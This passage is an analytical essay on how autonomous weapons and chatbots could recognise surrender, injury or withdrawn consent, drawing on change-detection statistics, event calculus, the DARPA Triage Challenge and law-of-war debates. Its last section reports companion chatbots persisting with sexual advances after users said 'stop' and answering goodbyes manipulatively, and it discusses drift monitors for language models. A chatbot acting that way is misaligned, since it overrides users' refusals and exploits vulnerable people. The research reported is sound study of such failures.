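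Lao and Sundaramoorthi (2019), in *Minimum Delay Object Detection from Video*, applied CUSUM to road scenes by adding up the results of existing single-frame detectors along each object's estimated path. On 21 videos containing 917 labelled objects, including cars, bicycles and pedestrians, the combined method had a shorter average delay than the single-frame detectors at every false-alarm rate. Running a fast, noisy detector on many frames also took less computation than running a slow, accurate one on a few. These results are encouraging for detecting surrender, although a person giving up is much harder to recognize than a car coming into view.

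Results on text are worse. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tried to detect when a language model starts to make things up, using 2,700 generated texts. In theory, the best possible detector would need about 1.3 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a false-alarm rate of 1% per token. The best real detectors took an average of 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, which were fewer than a third. When Itkin included missed cases, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

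An average delay calculated only from detected cases would be even more misleading for surrender, because people whose surrender the system never recognizes may be dead. Lao and Sundaramoorthi use a fairer measure, which assigns the longest possible delay to every object the detector misses.

Itkin also points out that a low false-alarm rate per step can still mean frequent false alarms over a whole text. His texts are about 120 tokens long, so each gives the detector about 120 chances to be wrong. If those chances were independent, a 1% rate per token would produce at least one false alarm in 70% of texts with no errors.

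In conversations, a monitor may also start too late. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested monitors for drift in dialogues with language models. For one measure, in most set-ups, no threshold kept false alarms to the 5% target, and the other measures caught at most 11% of drifts within 33 turns. This was partly because the monitor had to collect data first and could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. On artificial data, a version of CUSUM without this waiting period caught a moderate shift within about three turns in 45% of cases and a larger one nearly every time, while the original monitor caught neither. Many conversations with chatbots end well before turn 40, so a monitor for withdrawn consent has to work from the first message.

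### Why successive frames are not independent

The calculations for the soldier assume that each look provides new evidence, which is false for video. At 30 frames per second, three frames cover a tenth of a second, so a man who is faking in the first frame is still faking in the third.

At 10% faking, a program that treats three frames of raised hands as independent multiplies the odds of surrender by 7 × 7 × 7, which raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.875. If the three frames really amount to one sighting, the probability should be only 0.125. The mistake is more dangerous when it lowers the probability of surrender. Suppose a wall hides a surrendering soldier's arms for ten frames. A program that counts each frame as separate evidence that his hands are down will cut the odds of surrender by a factor of nearly 60,000, even though the frames show only that a wall is blocking the view.

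Messages from the same person are also not independent evidence. If someone jokingly writes "stop, you're killing me" three times, the third message adds little evidence beyond the first, because all three reflect the same sense of humour. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for treating a chatbot's interactions as one dependent process instead of isolated pairs of prompts and responses, because each message responds to what came before.

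*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which applies CUSUM to a language model's written reasoning, argues that the method's guarantees still hold approximately when observations depend on each other. This claim has a mathematical basis in an extended CUSUM, described by Veeravalli and Banerjee, that comes close to the best possible delay with dependent data. But the extended version uses the probability of each observation given all the earlier ones, and the result holds only as false alarms become very rare. The result therefore doesn't apply to a program that combines frames as if they were independent and decides after three of them.

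Lao and Sundaramoorthi do assume independence, reasoning that once the program knows what an object is and where it is going, only random disturbances remain. Their detector worked well on real video, so the assumption needn't prevent a detector from working, but a shadow or an obstacle can affect many frames in a row. Correcting for dependence is not simple either. Itkin found that successive scores were strongly correlated and that the standard correction overstated the delay about tenfold.

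A better remedy is to look for a different kind of evidence. If an operator tells the soldier to step away from his rifle and he does, that is far stronger evidence of surrender than another hundred frames of raised hands, because a man who is faking has a reason not to obey.

### Statuses that persist until an event ends them

The event calculus, a logical formalism that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is another way to represent changes of status. In it, events start and end properties that vary over time, and a property persists until an event ends it. *Probabilistic Event Calculus for Event Recognition* (2012) calls this the common-sense "law of inertia".

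Farrell, Sergot and colleagues, in *Using the Event Calculus for Tracking the Normative State of Contracts*, used it to track which obligations, permissions and powers are in force under a contract at any given time. In their example, an email provider's monthly bill gives the customer an obligation to pay within a month. If the month passes without payment, the provider gains the power to end the service without notice. Article 41 fits the same form:

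- a surrender starts the person's protection and ends the permission to attack;
- a hostile act or an attempt to escape ends the protection and starts the permission again.

Rules like these are easy to inspect because anyone can look up the event that made an attack permissible. A probability of 0.047 is much harder to trace to a cause. But the rules work only if the system is informed of each event. Farrell and colleagues assume that it is, which is reasonable for a payment because a payment leaves a record. If smoke hides a surrender, the system has no record of it, and by the law of inertia the old permission remains in force indefinitely.

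Skarlatidis, Artikis and colleagues (2012), in *A Probabilistic Logic Programming Event Calculus*, tested the approach on 28 staged surveillance videos in which actors walked, met, fought and left objects behind. Their program could take into account the tracking software's confidence score for each movement it reported. This helps with doubtful events, but not when the software reports no event, because there is then nothing to assign a probability to. Also, under their rules, a property that an event ends still holds until the next time step. This delay is harmless if a step is one video frame, but could be fatal if a step is ten seconds.

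A timer can make permission lapse in the event calculus. Each clear look would start a permission, and a timed event would end it three steps later unless another look had renewed it. Farrell and colleagues already include timers in their language and use them for payment deadlines.

What the system may do next depends on whether it forbids or permits actions by default. Farrell and colleagues adopt a "closed policy", under which any action without a permission is forbidden. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), on detecting violations when some actions go unseen, uses an open policy, under which everything is permitted unless a rule forbids it. A weapon that lost its records could not fire under the closed policy but could fire at anyone under the open one. The law of war roughly follows the open policy for enemy soldiers, so a closed policy would again be stricter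 than the law requires. For a chatbot, it makes sense to apply the closed policy to things that need consent, such as cruelty, and the open policy to ordinary help.

A system works best when it uses probabilities to judge whether a surrender has happened and rules to work out what follows from it.

### Changes that reverse

Classical change detection assumes that a machine which breaks stays broken, but people can change back. Itkin's model allows for changes in both directions in text written by a language model. In it, a language model that is being accurate has a 0.4% chance of starting to make things up at each token. Once it has started, it has a 91% chance of continuing at each token, so it makes things up for about 11 tokens on average.

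A program could treat surrender in the same way, with a chance *r* per step that a protected person resumes fighting. But if someone goes out of view and there is no new evidence, *p* drifts towards *s* / (*s* + *r*), whatever its starting value. If *s* is 1% and *r* is 5%, this limit is 0.17, which is above the threshold, so a man last seen with his hands up stays protected. If *r* is 30%, the limit is only 0.03. His *p* then falls from 0.59 to below the threshold in ten steps, and the weapon may attack him although nobody has seen him do anything hostile.

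Under Article 41, only a hostile act or an attempt to escape ends protection, however much time has passed. A system should therefore let permission to attack lapse when it has no fresh evidence to support it, but end protection only when it has evidence of such an act. The same applies to a chatbot, which should not go back to harsh criticism just because ten polite messages have gone by.

### Looking again

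A program can sometimes take another look before it decides. Suppose that, at 10% faking, *p* is 0.03, slightly below the threshold. If the weapon fires now, the expected loss is 0.03 × 20, or 0.6 of a false alarm. If the program takes one more independent look and then follows the cost rule, the expected loss is about 0.28. The extra look is worth taking as long as the delay does less harm than about a third of a false alarm. Delay does almost no harm when a drone is circling over an empty field, but it may do a great deal if the soldier is aiming at a convoy.

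A system that abstains also needs something to do in the meantime. Xie suggests that an alarm could trigger a fallback, a human review or the suspension of a feature. Whatever the system does while it waits is a decision, so a chatbot that keeps harshly criticizing a writer until it is more certain has not abstained. It could ask the writer in a single sentence.

### Can a right have a price?

A soldier who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked, and rights are supposed to hold even when violating them would be useful. But setting the threshold by weighing false alarms against misses seems to weaken that protection as false alarms become more harmful relative to misses. If a false alarm were nine times as harmful as a miss, the threshold would be 0.9, and a weapon could shoot someone who was 85% likely to have surrendered.

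A miss needs a finite weight. If it counts as infinitely bad, the threshold is zero and nobody may ever attack, since there is always some chance that the target has just given up. Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* describes this difficulty for believers in absolute moral constraints. Such constraints forbid almost everything if an act is allowed only when it certainly violates none of them, and almost nothing if any chance that it violates none is enough to allow it.

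A common answer is a fixed threshold of probability, but Tarsney notes two problems with it. It seems arbitrary that an act could be fine at 27% and strictly forbidden at 28%. Small risks also add up. If a weapon fires at 100 people, each with an independent 4% chance of being protected, it stays below a threshold of 4.8% every time but has a 98% chance of attacking at least one protected person.

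Tarsney derives a threshold without weighing a constraint against ordinary costs. In the simplest cases, the morally safe option is required once the risky one is at least 50% likely to violate a constraint. This avoids the charge of arbitrariness. But at 10% faking, shooting the soldier has only a 0.125 probability of violating the constraint, so Tarsney's simplest rule would not forbid it, whereas the cost rule does. Tarsney's main example is a promise to help a friend paint her house, and the threshold may not carry over to killing.

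*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) rejects a threshold for killing modelled on "beyond a reasonable doubt" and prefers to adapt decision theory to a morality of rights. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar explains why decision theory can be consistent with such a morality. The numbers it assigns to outcomes measure how strongly moral reasons support them, not how much good they do, so they can reflect the view that killing a protected person is much worse than failing to save someone. He adds that if philosophers don't develop such a theory, "the AI agents of the future will all be consequentialists", who judge acts only by their results.

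This is a good answer to the complaint about numbers, but it doesn't stop a commander from claiming that today's mission is important enough to justify a threshold of 0.9. The designers could prevent that by setting a maximum threshold before the weapon is used and not letting a mission's value raise it. Any threshold they choose still implies a judgment about how bad a false alarm is compared with killing someone who has surrendered. At 0.9, the weapon will act as if a false alarm were nine times as bad, even if the designers never discussed the comparison.

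## Weapons that must recognize surrender and injury

To calculate the probability that a soldier has surrendered, a weapon's designers need to know how often raised hands are visible during surrenders and how often at other times. Both numbers depend on the weapon's camera, the camera's height, the light and the enemy's habits, so someone has to measure them. Published tests of surrender detection that give error rates are hard to find. Researchers have tested machines much more thoroughly on finding wounded people and assessing their injuries.

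### What a drone can see

To recognize raised hands, a program typically finds a person in the image, locates the joints and checks whether the wrists are above the shoulders. It also has to follow the same person from frame to frame and look for a weapon. All of these steps require the person to cover enough pixels in the image. With an ordinary high-definition camera (1,920 pixels wide, with a 60-degree field of view), a man standing 200 metres away is about 15 pixels tall, and his hand is one or two pixels long. At 20 metres he is 150 pixels tall and his hand about 15 pixels long. Zooming in shows one man in more detail but leaves the others out of the frame. A camera directly overhead shows mostly his head and shoulders, and his raised arms point at the lens.

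In 2015 Sparrow argued that picking out enemy soldiers is much easier than telling that they have dropped their weapons, left cover and put their hands up, and this still seems right. He also wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognize objects from a moving machine, in natural light and in many environments. That claim is out of date, since robots now find casualties in smoke and darkness.

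Sparrow suggests that a weapon might identify enemy troops by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. A soldier who drops his rifle at his feet would still match that description, so a detector can be very good at finding soldiers but unable to tell when one has surrendered.

Wounded people are harder still to recognize, because they may make no gesture. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) treats a person's visible condition as a "passive protective emblem", by analogy with the red cross on an ambulance. An autonomous weapon would have to recognize this condition from ordinary or infrared images and, if possible, inform its operator. It would also have to distinguish wounded soldiers from soldiers lying in ambush, who aren't protected. The analogy is weakest here, because a red cross is useful for looking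 like nothing else on a battlefield, while a wounded soldier can look almost exactly like one lying in ambush.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The best public evidence on how well machines assess injuries comes from a triage competition run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Triage means quickly assessing casualties to decide who needs care first. Teams sent drones and ground robots into mock disasters to find casualties and report their injuries.

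The University of Maryland's RoboScout team starts with drones that carry visible-light and infrared cameras. The location of each person the drones identify appears on a map at the base station, according to Maryland Today's *Robots to the Rescue*. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar system in which ground robots then drive to each person.

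Smoke, dust or an obstacle often blocks part of the view, so some teams combine several sources of evidence. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) reports field tests in which robots assessed 20 casualties using only non-contact sensors. The software combined the outputs of several perception programs to estimate each person's condition from incomplete observations. A correct report of severe bleeding or respiratory distress earned four points if it came within the "golden window", when treatment is likely to prevent death, and two points if it came later. In a weapon, a late report would be useless because the missile would already have struck.

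DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* gives the results for 2024 and 2025, and DARPA's *Systems Competition* describes the tasks for the 2026 finals. The scoring changed every year, so the results cannot be compared across events.

| Event | Task | Leading result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Battlefield, convoy ambush and airplane crash | DART, with 92.5 points |
| September 2025 | Attack on a C-130 aircraft and an ambush at night | DART, with 728 points |
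| November 2026 | Four component tests, then an exercise with human medics | RoboScout, which won the $1.5 million grand prize |

The robots were unreliable in the first year. Eleven teams made three runs each, and 13 of the 33 runs scored zero. The rules in DARPA's *Challenge Event 1* gave teams 20 to 30 minutes per run and required robots to stay at least a metre away from casualties. One team's technical problems in the airplane crash scenario left too little data for a full analysis, so *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) concentrates on the other two scenarios.

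In 2025, DARPA scored each team by adding up the injury components it identified correctly and subtracting penalties for wrong reports. The team DART scored 536 in the C-130 scenario and 192 in the night ambush, while UAS-DTU scored 109 and 278. The scenarios differed in more than lighting, so these scores don't isolate the effect of darkness. But they suggest that good performance in one setting is a poor guide to performance in another, which matters for any weapon that an army tests on a range and then uses in a city.

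The 2026 finals took place at Disaster City, a training site in Texas. The first part consisted of four tests, or "gates", each scored from 0 to 100:

1. Find as many casualties as possible in 15 minutes. Earlier finds earned more points, and each false alarm reduced the score.
2. Identify the severely injured within 5 minutes, with the casualties' positions already known.
3. Report the type and location of injuries, how responsive each person was and how urgently they needed evacuation.
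4. Estimate heart rate and breathing rate from a distance. This gate was optional.

Teams that passed the gates without human control went on to work with medics. Half the score for this part depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and triaged casualties. The other half depended on how many severely injured people the medics treated in time and how well the team chose whom to evacuate. A team also got 15 bonus points if its machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of the exercise. *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026) describes the last scenario, in which a tornado had hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in basements or slumped in cars, and others were walking around asking for help. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots.

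DART won the gates for finding casualties, rapid triage and trauma assessment, while RoboScout won only the one for vital signs. RoboScout still took the grand prize because it did best in the exercise with medics, so the most accurate machine is evidently not always the one that helps people most.

DARPA's list of winners doesn't include the gate scores. Scores from the first two gates would not show a miss rate anyway, because they combine speed with accuracy. A team could get 60 by finding everyone slowly or most people quickly. Scores from the third gate would be more informative, because it measured the share of assessments that were correct. Those assessments included responsiveness, the closest thing in the competition to Article 41's test of unconsciousness.

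### Why a triage robot is not yet a surrender detector

A triage robot's correct report of "unresponsive" answers part of the legal question, but an enemy fighter, unlike the casualties a triage robot examines, has a reason to deceive it. If he is lying still and ignoring a loudspeaker, he may be unconscious or may be waiting for the robot to leave. Breathing and heart rate are of limited help, because both blood loss and fear can cause a fast pulse.

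Triage categories are also wrong for deciding whether a weapon may attack someone. *ATRACT* (2026), a research project on triage by drone in contested environments, sorts injuries into low, mild and severe, with a human overseeing the results. The test under Article 41 is whether the person can still defend himself. A man with a severe stomach wound may be able to fire a rifle for several minutes, while a man with no visible injury may have been knocked unconscious by a blast. A weapon designer would need new training examples, labelled by what the person could still do.

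Distance and time are easier to fix. An attack drone can't usually stay a metre from an armed man for several minutes, but its owners could send it closer than they would send a soldier, since they would lose only a machine if they were wrong. Developers could probably reuse some of the perception software with little change. They would need a different threshold for judging that someone is injured, because a false alarm in triage wastes a medic's time, but one in battle may leave a dangerous enemy free to shoot.

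### A weapon that can only hold back

Jason Scholz, Jai Galliott, Kate Devitt and colleagues have proposed a more modest use of the same technology. Their AI would stop an attack if it detected signs that the attack was forbidden, but it would not choose targets. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) lists what the AI might detect: protected symbols and places, basic signs of surrender, and potentially people who are *hors de combat*. The paper describes these tasks as ranging from easy to difficult but not impossible. It demonstrates an easy one, using a standard object-detection program called Faster R-CNN to find the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital.

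This design doesn't have to be very accurate to do some good. If a human has already decided to fire at a man who is surrendering, a detector that misses the surrender leaves the man no worse off than having no detector. One that recognizes 60% of surrenders would prevent 60% of these mistakes.

That reasoning assumes that the humans stay as careful as before, but they may not if they expect the machine to catch their errors. Suppose they would make 100 mistakes without the machine. With a detector that catches 60% of mistakes, the benefit disappears once they make 250, because 100 would still get through. With a 90% detector, it disappears once they make 1,000. A weak detector that everyone trusts could be worse than none, and an army would have to test the soldiers and the machine together to find out.

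The other problem is false alarms. An enemy who learns what stops the weapon can trigger one by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck or faking a surrender. False alarms matter less here than they would in a fully autonomous weapon, because a human can look again and order a second attack. But if the human can always override the machine, the machine can't prevent a deliberate killing like the one in 2007, when the Apache crew understood the surrender and attacked anyway.

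An automatic veto would be most useful late in an attack. The operator who launched a missile may have clearly seen a man holding a rifle but have no way of seeing him drop it ten seconds later. A camera in the missile could still capture this, and the veto could spare him if the missile still had time to turn away or explode harmlessly.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Soldiers also miss surrenders, so it seems unfair to reject a machine just because it sometimes does. Sparrow sets out three possible standards for judging such machines.

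| Standard | What the machine must do | Main argument for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual soldiers | Recognize surrender about as often as soldiers do in the field | Anything better than this saves lives |
| Reasonable expectation | Do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check | People who surrender are owed no less because their enemy sent a machine |
| Near perfection | Almost never attack someone who has surrendered | Surrender gives a right to complete protection, and there is no obvious limit to how good a machine can become |

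The first standard is lower than the second because real soldiers are sometimes negligent, or don't bother to look. The roboticist Ronald Arkin defends a version of it for the general duty to attack only combatants. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, makes the related argument that critics of autonomous weapons idealize human judgment and overlook how fear, anger, fatigue and bias distort decisions in combat. A machine feels none of these and has no life of its own to protect, so it can take the risk of waiting.

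Several cases support Heller. Commander Morral's crews saw men waving cloth hours before the raid on the platforms, and he told his subordinates not to report it. But such cases don't show that a machine would do better, because its owners would decide what counts as surrender. If the lawyer who advised the Apache crew had helped to write a drone's instructions, every drone of that type might have ignored people who surrendered to aircraft.

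Sparrow doesn't choose between the standards, but he says that people who justify the laws of war by their results should favour the first, while those who base them on rights should insist at least on the second. The second seems to fit Article 41 best, because the article's phrase "should be recognized" already requires human attackers to notice what a reasonable combatant would. It would be odd if an army could avoid that duty by using a machine that recognizes surrender or injury no better than its most careless soldier.

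The third standard is easier to defend than it sounds, since Sparrow means near-perfect accuracy and accepts that nobody can prove a system never fails. But verifying that a system meets it is very hard. If a detector recognized all 54 people in a test as large as the last triage scenario, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testers would need about 300 surrenders without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. These figures also assume that the test resembles real surrenders, with smoke, distance, bad light and people too frightened to surrender properly.

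Even the lowest standard, that a weapon do as well as human soldiers, is difficult to apply because nobody knows how often soldiers miss surrenders. The people whose surrenders were missed are often dead, and the attackers wrote the reports. Researchers could roughly estimate the rate by filming actors who surrender, fake surrender or keep fighting, and showing the same footage to soldiers and to the machine. Without such a comparison, no data supports the claim that a weapon is "better than a human".

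### Short and long leashes

How much a weapon needs to recognize also depends on how long it operates alone. Sparrow describes a weapon as on a "tight" leash when it reaches its target quickly and chooses among a few targets that a human was watching at launch. The human can check for surrender before firing. On a "long" leash, the weapon travels or waits for a long time and may attack targets that nobody picked out in advance. His example is an underwater vehicle that hunts all military shipping across a wide area.

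Sparrow compares a weapon on a tight leash with a torpedo. An American Mk 48 fired at maximum range may take as long as 40 minutes to reach a ship, which could surrender in the meantime. Destroying the ship would then be a tragedy, but the person who fired would have done nothing wrong as long as the ship was a lawful target at launch and gave no sign that it was about to surrender. People also don't blame the torpedo's designers for not equipping it to detect surrender.

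The comparison is persuasive for a weapon that reaches its target in seconds. It is less persuasive for one that takes 40 minutes, carries a camera and could abort the attack. A designer who could easily have added a late check, but didn't, has a weaker excuse than the designers of a torpedo that had no camera.

The risk of hitting someone who has surrendered grows with the time since a human last looked at the target. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one soldier in 1,000 surrenders each minute, and that those who surrender wait an average of two hours to be taken into custody. If a missile without a surrender detector hits its target 30 seconds after a human last looked, there is a 0.05% chance that the target has surrendered since then. After 40 minutes, about 3% of the soldiers still in the area have surrendered. Captors gradually remove people who have surrendered, as Sparrow notes,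 so the figure levels off at 12%, which is the surrender rate multiplied by the average wait.

A weapon that roamed the area for a day and attacked every soldier it found would thus target a protected person in about one of every eight attacks. If it recognized 90% of surrenders, the share would fall to just over 1%, which is still more than 20 times the risk from the missile that arrived in 30 seconds and recognized nothing. Shortening the time a weapon operates can therefore protect people more than improving its detector.

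One response is that the commander who launches the weapon can do this calculation in advance and take responsibility for the result. Sparrow objects that the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person whose life is at stake, and when a weapon operates with little supervision, no human has checked whether that person has surrendered. If the duty is owed to each person, a low average risk of attacking people who have surrendered does not satisfy it. Sparrow also objects that the commander comes close to denying quarter, as with a weapon that recognizes only beacons. He admits that this second objection depends on whether the rule only forbids denying quarter on purpose or also requires armies to safeguard the opportunity to surrender.

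Sparrow accepts that requiring a human check before each attack could solve this problem, but says it would give up the main advantages of autonomy, which are fighting when the enemy jams communications and reacting faster than people can. He also warns against requiring the check only in doubtful cases, because the weapon may be confidently wrong. For example, if it assigns a probability of 0.01 that a man is surrendering when he is, it won't refer the case to a human.

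### Wood's comparison with bombs

Nathan Wood thinks critics ask too much of autonomous weapons, though he and Umbrello argued that powerless soldiers are already out of combat. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2025) argues that the law regulates how people use weapons more than the weapons themselves. An army may lawfully use artillery, although a shell can't recognize anyone. For Wood, lawfulness depends on whether the commander chose a suitable weapon for the place and took the required precautions.

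Wood judges surrender by the public act, so a machine would not have to infer the intention behind it. Most of the recognized gestures also make it harder to go on fighting, since a man can't easily fire a rifle he has put down. Wood says that machines can reliably recognize such patterns and that some existing platforms already do. This is plausible for a man standing in the open in daylight, but it doesn't follow that machines can do the same when he is half hidden by a wall. The claim of reliability needs an error rate to support it.

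Wood argues that which injuries an attacker "should" recognize depends on what the attacker can know. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at an enemy before they shoot, so under the law they should notice many wounds that a helicopter crew would miss. He relies on the Rendulic Rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg, under which courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Remote fighters would therefore not have to recognize every wounded man, and a method of attack isn't illegal just because it makes wounds hard to see.

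This argument is strong for a bomb dropped from 10,000 metres, but it can count against a drone. A small drone hovering 20 metres above a trench may have a better view than the infantry. If its camera records a man with no weapon and a missing leg, the information is available in one sense, although no human has seen it. An army could hardly defend an attack on him by saying that nobody had looked at the picture. Owners should therefore have to make a weapon recognize more when its sensors can detect more.

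Wood does accept a limit of this kind, writing that attackers must either be able to recognize incapacity or be "limited in such a way" that they attack only people who are clearly not incapacitated. A drone that can't tell whether a motionless man is wounded could meet this requirement by attacking only people who are running or firing. This would spare some healthy soldiers who keep still, which an army may well find unacceptable.

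### Should autonomous weapons target people at all?

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people, prohibit those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the rest. Article 36, a British-based campaign group named after the treaty provision on legal reviews of new weapons, also opposes using sensors to target people. It objects that this treats a person as a set of measurements that match a target profile.

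The best argument for this position is that a person's status can change in a second, by a gesture or a wound, while a radar station's status usually can't. A weapon that attacks only objects doesn't have to recognize most of the changes that Article 41 covers. States could also check compliance more easily, because showing that a weapon's software contains no human target profile is simpler than showing that its surrender detector works in fog.

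A ban on targeting people would not solve the whole problem, because people inside tanks and ships can also surrender or be wounded. Sparrow points out that even an attack aimed only at a gun may kill its crew. He also rejects "non-lethal" weapons as a complete answer, since rubber bullets and gas sometimes kill, and people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked with those either.

Surrender is easier to recognize when the target is a vehicle, however. Sparrow thinks it best to restrict autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare in which surrender is easy to detect or very rare. A submarine surrenders by surfacing and flying a white flag while the crew comes on deck, or by underwater telephone. The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which released a torpedo at passing submarines, attacked only submerged ones, so it was unlikely to hit a crew that had surrendered. Ships use flags and lights,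 which machines can read fairly well. The signal for aircraft is less clear. Sparrow says there is no widely agreed one, whereas Wood says that pilots can waggle their wings, so a programmer can't safely assume either is right.

Heller's argument against a ban still has some force. If a machine could one day recognize surrender better than frightened soldiers do, banning it would mean that some people who had surrendered would be killed. The ICRC could reply that this is a reason to let machines block attacks on people, as Scholz and colleagues propose, but not to let them start attacks. That reply seems right as long as soldiers are there to make the decision. It is less convincing when the alternative to an autonomous drone is an artillery barrage, which would kill the same people with no check for surrender.

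### The November 2026 conference and American policy

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as landmines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on a new agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting these negotiations.

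When the conference ended on 21 November, states had agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and had made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Campaigners said most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

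The government experts who had prepared the talks did agree in 2026 on a definition, which covers systems that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results without a human operator stepping in. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this is far too broad because it would include missile interceptors, whose debris can kill someone on the ground. The definition's breadth matters for surrender because a treaty might require every weapon it covers to recognize people who are *hors de combat*. That requirement would be sensible for a drone that hunts infantry but pointless for a system that shoots down missiles.

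The American definition, in a Defense Department directive of January 2023, is similar but also covers systems that can't kill anyone. As Lundgren and Wood observe, this kind of definition includes even landmines, which can't recognize a surrender. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it makes senior officials review many new systems before the military develops and fields them. "Appropriate" judgment need not mean that a human approves each attack, so an officer may exercise it by choosing the area, targets and duration before launch, and never see a person who later tries to surrender.

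## Chatbots and agents when a person's situation changes

People often change what a chatbot may say to them in the middle of a conversation, and they seldom do it formally. A user of a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner, says "no" to its flirting. Someone who wanted help with an essay mentions that they no longer want to live. Unlike a soldier under fire, a chatbot nearly always has time to ask a question. Five changes matter most:

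| What happens | What the chatbot should stop doing | What it should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user says no | Whatever the user has refused | Change course, or ask if the message is unclear |
| The user says goodbye | Trying to prolong the conversation | Say goodbye |
| The user reveals a crisis | Carrying on as before, or giving information that could help the user harm themselves | Ask about safety and point to human help |
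| The user turns out to be a child | Sexual or romantic talk and other adult material | Apply the protections for minors |
| The user steps out of a role-play | Treating the user's words as lines in a story | Answer the person, not the character |

The child's case is unusual because the user's status hasn't changed. The user was twelve from the first message, so any earlier sexual messages were wrong too, even if the chatbot had no way to detect the user's age.

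### Refusals that Replika ignored

The largest collection of ignored refusals comes from reviews of the companion app Replika. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, gathered 154,315 English-language reviews posted on the Google Play Store between 2017 and 2023. They discarded very short and very long reviews and kept the 35,105 negative ones. A language model picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment by the chatbot, and the researchers confirmed 800 of these by hand.

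In 177 of the 800, users complained that the chatbot persisted with sexual behaviour, in many cases after they had objected or said "no" or "stop". In 85, they described safety measures that had failed. Some had repeatedly voted down the chatbot's messages. Others had chosen a relationship setting such as "brother" to prevent flirting, but the chatbot still flirted with them.

These figures don't show how often Replika ignored a refusal. Harassment complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews, but most users who have a bad experience probably don't write a review. The researchers checked only the reviews the language model flagged, and they may have lost the most detailed accounts by discarding long reviews. The software is also old. For part of the period, Replika ran on a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Complaints fell sharply after the company restricted erotic role-play in early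 2023.

Many of these users had never agreed to anything sexual, so their "no" repeated a refusal they had already expressed by choosing the "brother" setting, rather than withdrawing a permission. The law of withdrawn consent better fits the case of a user who paid for the "romantic partner" setting and then complained that the chatbot assaulted them in role-play. That user had agreed to a romance, which does not mean agreeing to everything that follows.

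We can't tell from the reviews whether the chatbot failed to understand the refusals or understood them and carried on. There was a commercial reason to carry on, since 93 reviewers complained of sexual or romantic advances that led to an offer of a paid subscription, and a better classifier would not remove that incentive. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion chatbots, reports a more recent case in which a user told the chatbot to stop and it replied that it would continue. That chatbot had evidently processed the refusal. This is one user's account, but it shows that the problem did not end with GPT-2.

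Role-play makes refusals harder to recognize, because "stop" may be a line that the user has written for a character. Human role-players often put out-of-character remarks in double brackets, and a chatbot could treat these as coming from the real person, but some users don't know this convention. If a plain "stop" could come from either the character or the user, the chatbot can pause the scene and ask, which takes the user a few seconds.

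### What happens to a refusal afterwards

A program that recognizes a refusal also has to store it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compares how several companions and assistants that can message users unprompted do this. In an assistant called Leon, a language model judges whether the user's reply is a refusal, and if so, the program saves it as a lasting rule. If Leon treats a reply such as "maybe later" as a refusal, the user may never get a reminder they wanted, but if it doesn't, the user may keep getting offers they don't want.

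Another assistant, GAIA, has a standing instruction in its prompt not to repeat offers that the user has declined, so a refusal holds only as long as the model follows that instruction. Leon's approach is safer for a clear "no", but it makes understanding the user correctly the first time more important, because a rule based on a misreading also lasts. Letting users see and delete the stored rule would reduce that risk.

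### Pressing users who say goodbye

A goodbye is one of the easiest signals to detect. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched conversations from three chatbots for 60 common expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found a farewell in 23% of conversations on one chatbot and in about 12% on the other two. The share rose above half in very long conversations.

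They then tested how six popular companion apps respond. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app and said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app and sorted the replies by hand:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

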